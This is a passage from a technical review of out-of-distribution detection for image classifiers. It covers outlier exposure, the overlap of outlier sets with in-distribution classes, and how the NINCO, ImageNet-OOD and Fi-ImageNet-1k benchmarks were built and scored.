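The 2018 results don't separate the two effects. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, OE raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers from 87.9% to 93.3%. With the roles reversed, the AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. One possible reason is that a random web photograph is more likely to show one of 100 ID classes than one of ten, so more of the training outliers would have been ID images in the second case. But CIFAR-100 is also the harder dataset, and that alone may explain much of the difference.

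The ImageNet filter comes closer to removing whole classes, because ImageNet-1K consists of 1,000 classes from the larger collection. But any extra photographs of these classes in the larger collection stay in. Broader and narrower classes can also remain, since ImageNet takes its classes from the WordNet hierarchy. For the Places365 classifier, the filter covers only the ID scenes that are also ImageNet-1K classes.

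The Places365 results suggest that a shared source can also be a problem, even when the training and test outliers have no classes in common. OE raised the AUROC on ImageNet-1K outliers from 63.0% to 86.5%, but only from 61.5% to 63.1% on Places69, a set of 69 scene categories that are not in Places365. The ImageNet-1K outliers come from the same collection as the training outliers, while the Places69 outliers closely resemble the ID images. A detector that had only learned to tell ImageNet photographs from scene photographs would produce this pattern.

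### The replacement for Tiny Images

Later researchers can't simply repeat the 2018 procedure. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) note in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that use of Tiny Images has been discontinued because it contains biased and offensive images. They instead use 300K Random Images, which they describe as a de-biased subset that Hendrycks and colleagues prepared. The smaller size should matter little, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection was negligibly worse with only 50,000 of the Tiny Images.

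An outlier set with its offensive images removed can still contain ID classes. A photograph of a frog is harmless, but it is a wrong outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier because frog is a CIFAR-10 class. Whether a set is free of ID classes also depends on the ID dataset. Tamang and colleagues use 300K Random Images with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet-32, a low-resolution version of ImageNet-1K. The set may contain almost no ID classes for SVHN, since a random web photograph is unlikely to be a close-up of a house number, but many for ImageNet-32, since such a photograph could easily show one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

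Their formal rule for keeping the sets apart is also weaker than the one they need. It requires the intersection of all three sets to be empty:

training outliers ∩ test outliers ∩ ID images = ∅

Read literally, this rule only excludes images that are in all three sets at once. A CIFAR-10 classifier could train on the same house numbers it is tested on without breaking the rule, because none of them are in CIFAR-10. Tamang and colleagues evidently intend more, since they describe the training outliers as entirely separate from the test outliers. To require that, the rule has to apply to each pair of sets, and to classes as well as images.

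### How much variety is enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues tested how training outliers affect detection and reported the main results as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. At a given threshold, precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. AUPR is roughly the average precision over all recall values.

The two imaginary detectors A and B from the AUROC example both have an AUROC of 0.85. If we flag the images one at a time, starting with the lowest ID score, and note the precision each time we flag an outlier, the four values for A are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 0.80. For B, they are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 and 4/7, which average 0.89. B does better because its first three flags are all correct.

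Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ID images, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%. A detector that flags 90% of outliers and 10% of ID images has a precision of 64% at this ratio, but would have a precision of 90% with equal numbers of outliers and ID images. AUPR values from tests with different ratios are therefore not comparable.

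The table shows the average AUPR of a CIFAR-10 classifier with different training outliers. The first and last rows come from the paper's main results.

| Training outliers | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None (plain MSP) | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Training on outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes gives most of the improvement. Going from 10 to 30 classes adds 6.6 points, and adding more after that barely helps. Training on Tiny Images still works about five points better than training on 50 classes, perhaps because it covers many more subjects.

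CIFAR-100 is normally one of the eight test sets for this classifier. If it remained in the average, some of the rise could come from testing on classes that the detector had trained on. But this can't explain the whole rise from 10 to 30 classes. Plain MSP has an AUPR of 55.8% on CIFAR-100, so even a perfect score there would raise the average over the eight sets by only 5.5 points.

A bigger problem is that the number of images rises with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 10, 30 and 50 classes supply up to 5,000, 15,000 and 25,000 images. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that variety matters as well as size. Their best evidence is that 50,000 images from Tiny Images worked almost as well as the larger amounts they normally used, whereas the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

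The low variety of CIFAR-10 may not fully explain the second result, because ten classes of CIFAR-100 helped the CIFAR-10 classifier a lot. Some CIFAR-10 classes are also very similar to CIFAR-100 classes, such as truck and pickup truck. Training a network to be unsure about trucks could make it less sure about pickup trucks, which would cancel some of the benefit.

### Noise, altered images and difficult outliers

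Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise to ID images and using the results as training outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. Random noise would otherwise be a convenient source of outliers because it contains no classes.

*Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2023) found a small benefit from noise when networks were trained on "distilled" data, which replaces a large dataset with a few synthetic images per class (ten in this experiment). These networks are much weaker than normal ones, so all their detection scores are low. The average AUROC was 63.4% without training outliers, 66.8% with Gaussian noise, 66.7% with uniform noise, 66.3% with house numbers and 70.1% with 300K Random Images. The house numbers are real photographs but show only one subject, and they helped no more than noise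 did, which fits the view that variety matters more than realism alone.

Ma and colleagues then made outliers from the ID images by shuffling patches, inverting colour channels, blurring images until they were unrecognisable, or applying speckle noise. Hendrycks and colleagues had used some of the same alterations for validation outliers, but here the network trains on them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an alteration must change what the image shows. Otherwise the network becomes less confident on images of its own classes, and its classification gets worse.

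With the CIFAR datasets as ID, these altered images gave better average scores than the 300K Random Images dataset. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the test outliers, which included two sets of pure noise. The table shows average AUROCs for one of their distillation methods, with and without those two sets.

| ID dataset | Test outliers | 300K Random Images | Altered ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
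| CIFAR-10 | all seven sets | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | five sets of real images | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | all seven sets | 68.3% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | five sets of real images | 66.9% | 72.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the advantage falls from 12 points to about 6 when the noise sets are left out, and on CIFAR-10 it falls from 3.7 points to 1.2. A detector trained on speckled images has probably learned something about noise. The training and test outliers are similar in kind, even though noise has no classes for them to share. When the ID images were digits, the method did slightly worse than training on real photographs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of subjects that altered digits can cover.

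Training outliers don't always have to resemble the test outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained an SVHN classifier with Tiny Images as outliers, its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. This is a fairly easy case, because SVHN's house numbers all look alike and almost anything else looks different from them.

How closely the outliers resemble the ID data also matters. In experiments with text, Hendrycks and colleagues detected outliers significantly better after processing the training outliers to look more like the ID text. Without this step, the network could separate the two sets by superficial cues that were of little use for detecting other outliers. The same could happen with images if, say, all the training outliers had been resized differently from the ID images.

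Researchers can also search a large pool for difficult outliers, which is called outlier mining. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a related technique that gives difficult training outliers more weight. It improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made detection of simple ones, such as noise, slightly worse. Training only on difficult outliers may therefore make a detector worse at catching simple ones. Mining could also select more mislabelled images. Frogs are a CIFAR-10 class, so a frog left among the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier will look like a very difficult outlier.

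### The separate sets in OpenOOD v1.5

The first version of *OpenOOD* allowed training and test outliers to share classes. Zhang and colleagues, who include several of its developers, say this "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". That version's results for methods that train on outliers are therefore weak evidence of how well those methods detect outliers from unfamiliar classes.

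Version 1.5 requires the training, validation and test outliers to be disjoint. The table shows its outlier sets for each ID dataset. ImageNet-200 consists of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, but not the same 200 as Tiny ImageNet.

| ID dataset | Training outliers | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 (597 ImageNet-1K classes) | 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
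| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 (the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes) | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | none | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O |

Zhang and colleagues made TIN-597 in three steps:

1. Start with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.
2. Leave out the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, which supplies validation and test outliers. This leaves 800.
3. Use WordNet to find and remove 203 classes that are related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classes. This leaves 597.

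The third step serves two purposes. When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, the training outliers must exclude its classes because they are ID, and CIFAR-100's classes because they are test outliers. When CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset, the reasons are swapped. The same outlier training set can therefore be used for both benchmarks.

This filter is stricter than the one from 2018 because it removes whole classes and also considers related ones, but it may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues state that the 597 classes don't overlap with any test outlier class, yet none of the three steps deals with Places365, one of the test sets. ImageNet-1K and Places365 share some scene classes. Some of these may be among the 597, which would make the Places365 score of a detector trained on TIN-597 slightly too high.

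The photographs in TIN-597 were also collected for the same dataset as the Tiny ImageNet test outliers, and the two sets share a general style, although their classes differ. Zhang and colleagues observe that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers, and they give this pair as an example.

The ImageNet-200 benchmark has a similar weakness. One of its near-OOD test sets is SSB-hard, whose classes Vaze and his co-authors chose for their closeness to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. This is a sensible way to make hard outliers when all 1,000 classes are ID, but in ImageNet-200, 800 of them are training outliers. Many SSB-hard classes are therefore likely to be closer to a training outlier class than to any ID class. For a detector trained on ImageNet-800, SSB-hard may be easier than its name suggests, even though the two datasets share no classes.

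Zhang and colleagues provide no training outliers for the full ImageNet-1K because, they explain, it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test outliers, and no method that trains on outliers had demonstrated success on this dataset. The obvious source is the rest of ImageNet-22K, as in 2018, but it contains the 980 classes used in SSB-hard. Anyone who used it would have to remove those classes and their close relatives, then check the remaining images for overlap with NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Benchmark designers could instead choose the training outliers first and build the test sets from what is left, but the results would not be comparable with existing ones.

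As a result, the benchmark never ran OE and similar methods on its largest ID dataset, so their missing scores there don't show that the methods failed.

### Mixed and unlabelled pools

So far, any ID image in the outlier training set has counted as a mistake, but some methods are designed for a mixture of ID images and outliers. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes one called UDG, which Zhang and colleagues describe as using clustering to extract outliers from a mixed pool of additional images. In principle, such a method needs less filtering beforehand because it sorts the pool itself.

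The UDG scores in *OpenOOD v1.5* are not a good test of this ability, because UDG's training outliers come from TIN-597 or ImageNet-800, from which Zhang and colleagues had already excluded the ID classes. A fairer test would add known numbers of ID images to the pool and measure how quickly UDG and ordinary OE get worse.

MixOE, another method in the benchmark, blends ID images with training outliers pixel by pixel and trains the network so that its confidence falls gradually as the outlier becomes more prominent. The original images must still be labelled as ID or outlier, so mislabelled ones remain a problem.

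A more demanding version of the mixed pool uses "wild" data, meaning unlabelled images of the kind that a classifier receives in use. If π is the share of outliers, the pool can be written as

wild data = (1 − π) × ID images + π × outliers

If π is 10% and the pool has 10,000 images, about 9,000 of them show ID classes. Treating the whole pool as outliers would mislabel those 9,000, so the method has to estimate which images are outliers, or at least allow for the mixture.

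Wild data also changes what the test measures. In some of these settings, researchers deliberately draw the pool's outliers and the test outliers from the same distribution. This breaks the rule against shared classes, but for a good practical reason. A company that runs a classifier can collect the images it receives, and it mostly wants to detect more outliers like those. A high score in such a setting is evidence that the method can learn from unlabelled examples of the outliers it will face, but not that it will detect new kinds. Comparing this score with that of an OE detector that never saw the test classes would be unfair to OE.

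To measure detection of both seen and unseen outlier classes, a benchmark could put only some of the classes in the training pool and score the two groups separately. For example, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the pool could contain CIFAR-10 images and half the classes of CIFAR-100, after removing classes similar to those in CIFAR-10, such as pickup trucks. The test would use new images from both halves. If the halves are about equally difficult, the gap between the two scores would show roughly how much the detector gains from having a class in the pool.

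## How is an outlier set cleared of in-distribution classes?

A test outlier for an ImageNet-1K classifier must not show any of the 1,000 classes, which together cover much of what people photograph. Designers of the older test sets relied mainly on class names to exclude these classes. *In or Out?* examined 400 random images from each of the common sets and found ID objects in 2.5% to 59.5% of them, depending on the set. For three newer sets, NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k, people also looked at the photographs.

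### Why filtering by label fails

The cheapest way to get outliers for ImageNet-1K is to take ImageNet-21K, delete the 1,000 ID classes and keep the rest. Each class in both collections is a synset, WordNet's term for a set of synonyms that share one meaning. No ImageNet-1K class contains another, but a class in the rest of ImageNet-21K can be broader or narrower than an ID class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the example of "frozen dessert", whose photographs can show ice cream, an ID class. (This is William Yang's group at Princeton, not the group behind *OpenOOD*.)

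Removing every broader and narrower class catches such cases, but WordNet doesn't record every overlap. The synset "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet according to *In or Out?* its photographs mostly show German shepherds, which are an ID class. "Alley cat" has the same problem. Other classes differ in meaning but look almost the same in photographs. A viola is larger than a violin, but few people can tell them apart unless both are in the picture, so some photographs labeled "viola" probably show violins.

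A better list of relations between classes would fix the problem with police dogs, which is a case of categorical overlap, where the outlier class means the same thing as an ID class or is a kind of it. It wouldn't help with incidental overlap, where an ID object happens to be in a picture of something else, because a label usually names only one thing in a photograph. For example, plates and zebras are both ID classes, but some pictures of table knives include a plate, and many pictures of striped textures show zebras.

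*In or Out?* concludes that a clean and challenging outlier set needs manual checks, because a program that could reliably find ID objects in difficult images would already be the detector that the benchmark is meant to test.

### NINCO

Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) for *In or Out?* in four steps:

1. Choose a base class, which is a named class from an existing dataset or a new collection of web photographs.
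2. Compare it with the ID classes, using WordNet's definitions, the taxonomy of the nature website iNaturalist, and Wikipedia. Reject it if it fits any ID class.
3. Look at every image in the class. To help the person remember 1,000 classes, the screen shows the five ID classes that a Vision Transformer (ViT), a common type of image classifier, considers most likely.
4. Remove the image if an ID object is even partly visible, if there is any doubt, or if the outlier itself is missing, as in a picture of animal tracks.

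The second step uses a strict reading of the ID classes, which excludes a candidate if it fits any one of a class's keywords. An ImageNet class has several keywords, and its collectors searched the web for each of them, so a training image may fit only one. The orangutan class includes both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", the Latin name of the Bornean species alone. A Sumatran orangutan still fits "orangutan", so it can't be an outlier. The northern elephant seal can be an outlier because, although it resembles the ID class sea lion, it has no external ears and therefore isn't one.

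The finished set has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Thirty-five classes come from Species, a dataset of iNaturalist photographs, and seven from a dataset of food. The three researchers sorted every image themselves instead of paying outside labellers, which let them look up doubtful cases and apply the same standard throughout. The ViT's suggestions probably made some ID objects easier to notice than others, so any that remain are likely to be small or half-hidden objects that the ViT also missed.

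With 64 named classes, readers can see which outliers a detector misses. The best combination in the paper was a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K with MDS, the feature-distance detector also called the Mahalanobis distance. Its mean FPR95 over the classes was 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for MSP on the same network. However, it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they confuse with bagels. It accepted no images from several other classes.

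Unclear photographs don't seem to cause these errors. A ViT trained on the ImageNet-21K labels, which include "fur seal", classified the Galápagos fur seals correctly in 92% of the images.

MDS also did worse than MSP on some networks. On a ResNet-50, its mean FPR95 was 85.9%, compared with 72.4% for MSP. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts how far the image is from the average of all the training data, improved on MSP more consistently.

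The dataset's code repository, *NINCO* by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, also provides 17 synthetic tests and 2,715 cleaned images from 11 older outlier sets. The synthetic tests contain images such as plain black rectangles, which a camera could produce if its lens were covered. On a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet-1K, MDS accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, while MSP accepted none. A detector that scores well on cleaned photographs may therefore still miss outliers that are obvious to a person.

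### ImageNet-OOD

Most NINCO images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector may flag some of them because of their source. Yang and colleagues wanted to measure semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible, and took all their outliers from ImageNet-21K. This brought back the WordNet problems, which they dealt with by removing classes:

1. Remove the 1,000 ID classes and every class above or below them in WordNet.
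2. Remove the classes below "organism", because WordNet's treatment of living things is inconsistent. "Herbivore", for instance, isn't listed above "cattle". This left 5,074 candidates.
3. Keep only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with an ID class. The microwave's sisters include ovens and coffee makers. Compare example photographs of each sister and its ID relative, and select 1,000 classes that are clearly different.
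4. Remove classes that a network could reasonably treat as part of a known category.
5. Find the 1,000 remaining images whose ResNet-50 features are closest to ImageNet-1K validation images, and remove any images or whole classes that look the same as an ID class.

The third step made the work manageable by limiting comparisons to sister classes. This took 13,831 comparisons, whereas comparing all 5,074 candidates with all 1,000 ID classes would have taken more than five million. The step assumes that classes in different branches of WordNet are rarely confused, which isn't always true. For example, an aqualung is equipment and a scuba diver is a person, but nearly every photograph of an aqualung shows a diver wearing one. The fifth step caught the aqualung class.

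In the fourth step, Yang and colleagues widened each ID class to a broader category that still separated it from the other ID classes, and excluded everything in that category. They did this because a network may learn broader categories than the ID labels. For example, if the only ID classes were dog and vehicle, a network could separate them by learning "animal" and "vehicle", and would then treat a cat as an unusual member of a known class.

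The result is 31,807 images in 637 classes, checked less thoroughly than NINCO's. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) write in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that the makers of both sets inspected every image, but Yang and colleagues describe checking example photographs and the 1,000 closest images, then doing a six-hour final review. One person looking at all 31,807 images in six hours would have had about 0.7 seconds for each. The published class list includes "volleyball net" and "ski binding", and ImageNet-1K has classes for volleyballs and skis, so some incidental overlap probably remains.

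The list also contains no animals, apart from people in occupations such as astronaut and nurse. About 400 of the ImageNet-1K classes are animals, so ImageNet-OOD can't be used to test whether a detector confuses a new animal with a known one. More than half of NINCO's classes are species, so the two sets complement each other.

#### What happens when covariate shift is reduced

Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows the average AUROC for four of them. Max-Logit uses the largest logit without the softmax, ViM also uses parts of the features that ID images rarely use, and ASH-B discards the weaker feature values before computing its score. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the ID classes, which a detector should accept.

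| Detector | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |

On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source, the three newer detectors beat MSP by 3.3 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of all nine detectors, Max-Cosine, beats MSP by only 0.9 points.

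This comparison alone doesn't prove that covariate shift produced the earlier gains, because the two outlier sets also contain different classes. The last column is more direct evidence. ViM's 31.8% means that it scores a drawing of a known class as more out-of-distribution than a photograph of a new class in more than two-thirds of pairs. MSP does so in about half. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich barely changed the classifier's confidence, but the image's ViM score went from exceeding those of over 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images to exceeding those of only 62%.

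Even the small gain of Max-Logit may be of little use. Yang and colleagues split the ID images into those the network had labelled correctly and those it had labelled wrongly, and computed an AUROC for each group against ImageNet-OOD. For correctly labelled images, MSP scored 86.9% and Max-Logit 86.3%. For wrongly labelled ones, the figures were 54.7% and 61.8%. If 76% of ID images have correct labels, the overall AUROC is

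MSP: 0.76 × 86.9% + 0.24 × 54.7% = 79.2%

Max-Logit: 0.76 × 86.3% + 0.24 × 61.8% = 80.4%

Max-Logit performs better only because it gives higher scores to ID images that the classifier got wrong. This is an improvement under the usual definition, since those images are still ID, but it is worse for catching the classifier's mistakes.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues found outliers in the ImageNet-1K validation set. They started from ReImageNet, a 2026 project in which experts, with help from language models, relabelled all 50,000 validation images. The relabelling left 2,597 images without an ImageNet-1K class, with 474 marked as belonging to none and the other 2,123 as uncertain.

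For every candidate, annotators saw five kinds of evidence: a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ID classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image, and ID classes that people often confuse with the original label. They then followed a three-stage procedure:

1. Two annotators judge the image separately as an outlier, ID or ambiguous. To call it an outlier, they must name what it shows and find no ID object anywhere in the picture.
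2. If they agree, the verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, a third annotator joins them and they review the image together. Unless all three agree, it counts as ambiguous.

One accepted outlier, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The table lists the verdicts for all candidates.

| ReImageNet's mark | Candidates | Outlier | ID | Ambiguous |
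|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1K class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Of the 474 images that the earlier experts had placed outside ImageNet-1K, 42% showed an in-distribution object. Even careful experts can overlook one of 1,000 classes, so it helps to use several annotators and more evidence. However, the two annotators' judgements are not fully independent, because both read the same GPT-5.4 description, which could mislead them both.

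The 655 outliers show 522 different things. The annotators marked 358 of them as "fine-grained", meaning the object is closely related to the class in its original label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument.

These images also affect other benchmarks that count them as ID. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 50,000 validation images rejects 2,500. If a detector correctly rejects all 655 outliers in the validation set, about a quarter of those rejections are images that count as ID only because of a labelling error. In their own tests, Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the outliers and the ambiguous images from the ID side, leaving 48,365.

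### How difficult are the three sets?

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised classifiers with 21 post-hoc detectors on all three sets. For each of five classifiers, the table shows the lowest FPR95 that any detector reached. EVA02-L, a large transformer, was the most accurate of the eight. A detector that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
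|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0% | 25.7% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

For EVA02-L, the error rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k is 3.8 times the rate on NINCO. Vision-language models given lists of likely outliers do better, but their best FPR95 is still about 51%. The table reports the best detector for each set, chosen using the test outliers, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. This can't explain the gap, because this selection favours low error rates on every set.

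Differences in training data may explain part of the gap. EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of every ImageNet-OOD image, before it was trained on ImageNet-1K. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet-1K alone, and its gap between NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k is 21 points, compared with 48 for EVA02-L. From ResNet-50 to EVA02-L, the error fell by 42 points on NINCO but by only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Newer classifiers have therefore improved much more on NINCO than on outliers that resemble the ID classes closely enough to fool ImageNet's labellers.

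Yang and colleagues' finding that modern detectors hardly improve on MSP may hold for the convolutional networks they tested but not for newer classifiers. On Fi-ImageNet-1k with EVA02-L, MSP has an AUROC of 74.4%, while the four variants of the Mahalanobis distance reach 83.3% to 84.2%. The ID images and outliers come from the same validation set, so a difference in source can hardly explain this gain of about ten points. With ResNet-50, the best detector improves on MSP by only 2.4 points.

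### What the cleaning costs

Checking images by hand takes time, so clean sets tend to be small. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate how much this matters. If n is the number of outliers and p is the true share that a detector accepts, the standard error of the measured share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.65 and n = 655, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 69%. This interval is narrow enough to show that Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder than NINCO, but too wide to distinguish EVA02-L (65.0%) from DINOv3-7B (64.4%).

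A large number of images can also make a score look more precise than it is. NINCO has nine times as many images as Fi-ImageNet-1k but only 64 classes, and a detector tends to get images of the same class right or wrong together. For the ViT with MDS, the error rates of the 64 classes have a standard deviation of about 29 points. If another team chose 64 equally varied classes, the mean could easily change by three or four points (29 / √64 = 3.6). Fi-ImageNet-1k has fewer than two images per class on average, so one unusual class has little effect on its score.

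Nobody can draw a random sample of everything a user might photograph, so no statistical formula covers the choice of classes. The NINCO team chose classes that seemed varied and challenging. With more vehicles and fewer sea creatures, a different detector might have come first.

Fi-ImageNet-1k selects hard cases more strongly, because every outlier in it once passed a human check as a member of an ID class. As with ImageNet-O, the error rate is therefore a poor guide to everyday outliers, although this set doesn't put one particular network at a disadvantage.

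It may also penalise detectors for what the classifiers learned from wrong labels. ImageNet's training and validation images were collected in a similar way, and 655 of the 50,000 validation images (1.3%) are outliers with ID labels. At the same rate, the 1.28 million training images would include about 17,000. If some of the training images labelled "electric ray" show Denison barbs, the network learned to treat Denison barbs as ID. Researchers could test this by removing such images from the training set, retraining a classifier and measuring how far the FPR95 falls.

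All three procedures leave out images that people can't classify with confidence. In Fi-ImageNet-1k, the annotators excluded 980 ambiguous images and accepted 655 outliers. Leaving out ambiguous images makes the labels more reliable, but a deployed detector must also accept or reject images like these, such as blurred animals and half-hidden tools. The share of ambiguous images that a detector accepts would be worth reporting separately, although it wouldn't be an error rate, because those images have no reliable labels.

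### Should an object in the background make an image in-distribution?

*In or Out?* discusses a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. Orange is an ImageNet-1K class, but flying fox isn't. A ViT identified the oranges with high confidence, so MSP accepted the image. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so MSP flagged it. If the photograph counts as an outlier, the ViT is penalised for identifying something that is in the image, while the ResNet-50 gets credit despite its wrong prediction.

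NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k count an image as an outlier only if it contains no ID object, even in the background. This avoids penalising future classifiers for recognising small ID objects that current networks miss.

The other answer is to judge an image by its main subject. For detecting new classes, Yang and colleagues define ID images by their class label in the source dataset. They don't discuss the flying fox, but under their definition it would be an outlier whatever was behind it. Judging by the main subject suits many uses better. Someone who photographs an unknown animal and gets the answer "orange" has learned nothing about the animal. If the system in a car recognises a traffic light but not the object lying in the road below it, accepting the image because of the traffic light could be dangerous.

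The NINCO rule makes more sense for photo search, where any correct label is useful, while the main-subject rule is better for identifying a particular subject. In the second case, the benchmark should crop or mark the subject so that the input shows which object to name.

NINCO's score depends little on this choice because the dataset leaves out the disputed images instead of adding them to the ID side. The remaining images are outliers under either definition. Fi-ImageNet-1k returns images with a valid ID object to the ID side, but these 962 images make up only 2% of that side, so they can't move the threshold far. Neither score shows how a detector handles the flying fox and the oranges. To find out, a researcher would have to keep such pictures in a separate group and label them according to the intended use.

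## How do outlier exposure, GAN-based methods and OpenGAN work?

OE changes how a classifier is trained but keeps MSP as its score. GAN-based methods mostly use generated outliers in place of real ones, while OpenGAN can use both and takes its score from a separate network. Some methods that never train on real outliers still use them to choose their settings.

### The outlier exposure loss

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a classifier that already recognises the ID classes and train it for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) on ID images and training outliers together. The network minimises

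loss = average of −log f_y(x) over ID images + λ × average of H(U; f(x)) over training outliers

Here f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The ID term is the usual classification loss, called cross-entropy. The outlier term is the cross-entropy between U and the prediction:

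H(U; f(x)) = −(1/K) × (log f₁(x) + … + log f_K(x))

Suppose there are three classes and the network gives a training outlier the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the outlier term is (0.02 + 4.61 + 4.61) / 3 = 3.08. The table compares this with less confident predictions.

| Prediction on a training outlier | Outlier term | Multiplied by λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.08 | 1.54 |
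| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.03 | 1.02 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

The outlier term reaches its minimum, log 3 (about 1.10), when the network assigns equal probability to all three classes. A slight preference for one class raises it only a little, so the term mostly discourages very confident predictions.

Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for all image experiments and 1.0 for text. They chose these values early on, using validation outliers, so that the effect on classification accuracy was negligible. Training with OE from scratch sometimes worked better than adding it to an already trained classifier.

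Detectors that don't use MSP need a different outlier term. For example, for models that estimate how probable an image is without assigning a class, Hendrycks and colleagues used a ranking loss that pushes an outlier's estimate below an ID image's by some margin.

### What an ideal network would learn from OE

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out which predictions minimise the OE loss. Let p(ID|x) be the probability that image x comes from the ID data and not from the training outliers, and let p(y|x, ID) be the probability of class y if x is an ID image. An ideal network with unlimited data would predict

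f_y(x) = p(ID|x) × p(y|x, ID) + (1 − p(ID|x)) / K

If an image has a 0.2 probability of being ID, and a 0.9 probability of being a horse given that it is ID, a ten-class classifier trained with outlier exposure would ideally predict horse with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 / 10 = 0.26. A network trained only on ID images would predict 0.9.

In this formula, λ acts as the assumed number of outliers per ID image. This allows an estimate of the harm from ID images left among the training outliers. If frogs make up 10% of the ID images and 0.1% of the outliers, and λ is 0.5, then p(ID|x) for a typical frog is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001), or 0.995, so the ideal network would lose almost no confidence. If frogs also made up 10% of the outliers, its confidence in a clear frog would drop to 0.70. Real networks can deviate from this ideal, but a small share of stray frogs probably does little harm.

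### Two simpler uses of training outliers

A binary classifier learns only to separate ID images from training outliers. Its single output estimates p(ID|x), and it needs no class labels. Another option is to give the ordinary classifier an extra class, K+1, and label every training outlier with it.

The extra-class network offers two possible scores. Let m be the largest p(y|x, ID), meaning the confidence in the best class if the image is ID. For ideal networks, the scores are:

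- **s₁ = p(ID|x).** This is the output of the binary classifier, and also one minus the probability of the extra class.
- **s₂ = p(ID|x) × m.** This is the largest probability that the extra-class network gives to any ID class.
- **s₃ = p(ID|x) × (m − 1/K) + 1/K.** This is the MSP after OE.

The scores can rank the same images differently. In this example with ten classes, image A is a blurred animal that is probably ID but could be any of several species. Image B looks like an outlier, but if it is ID, it is almost certainly a ship.

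| Image | p(ID\|x) | m | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

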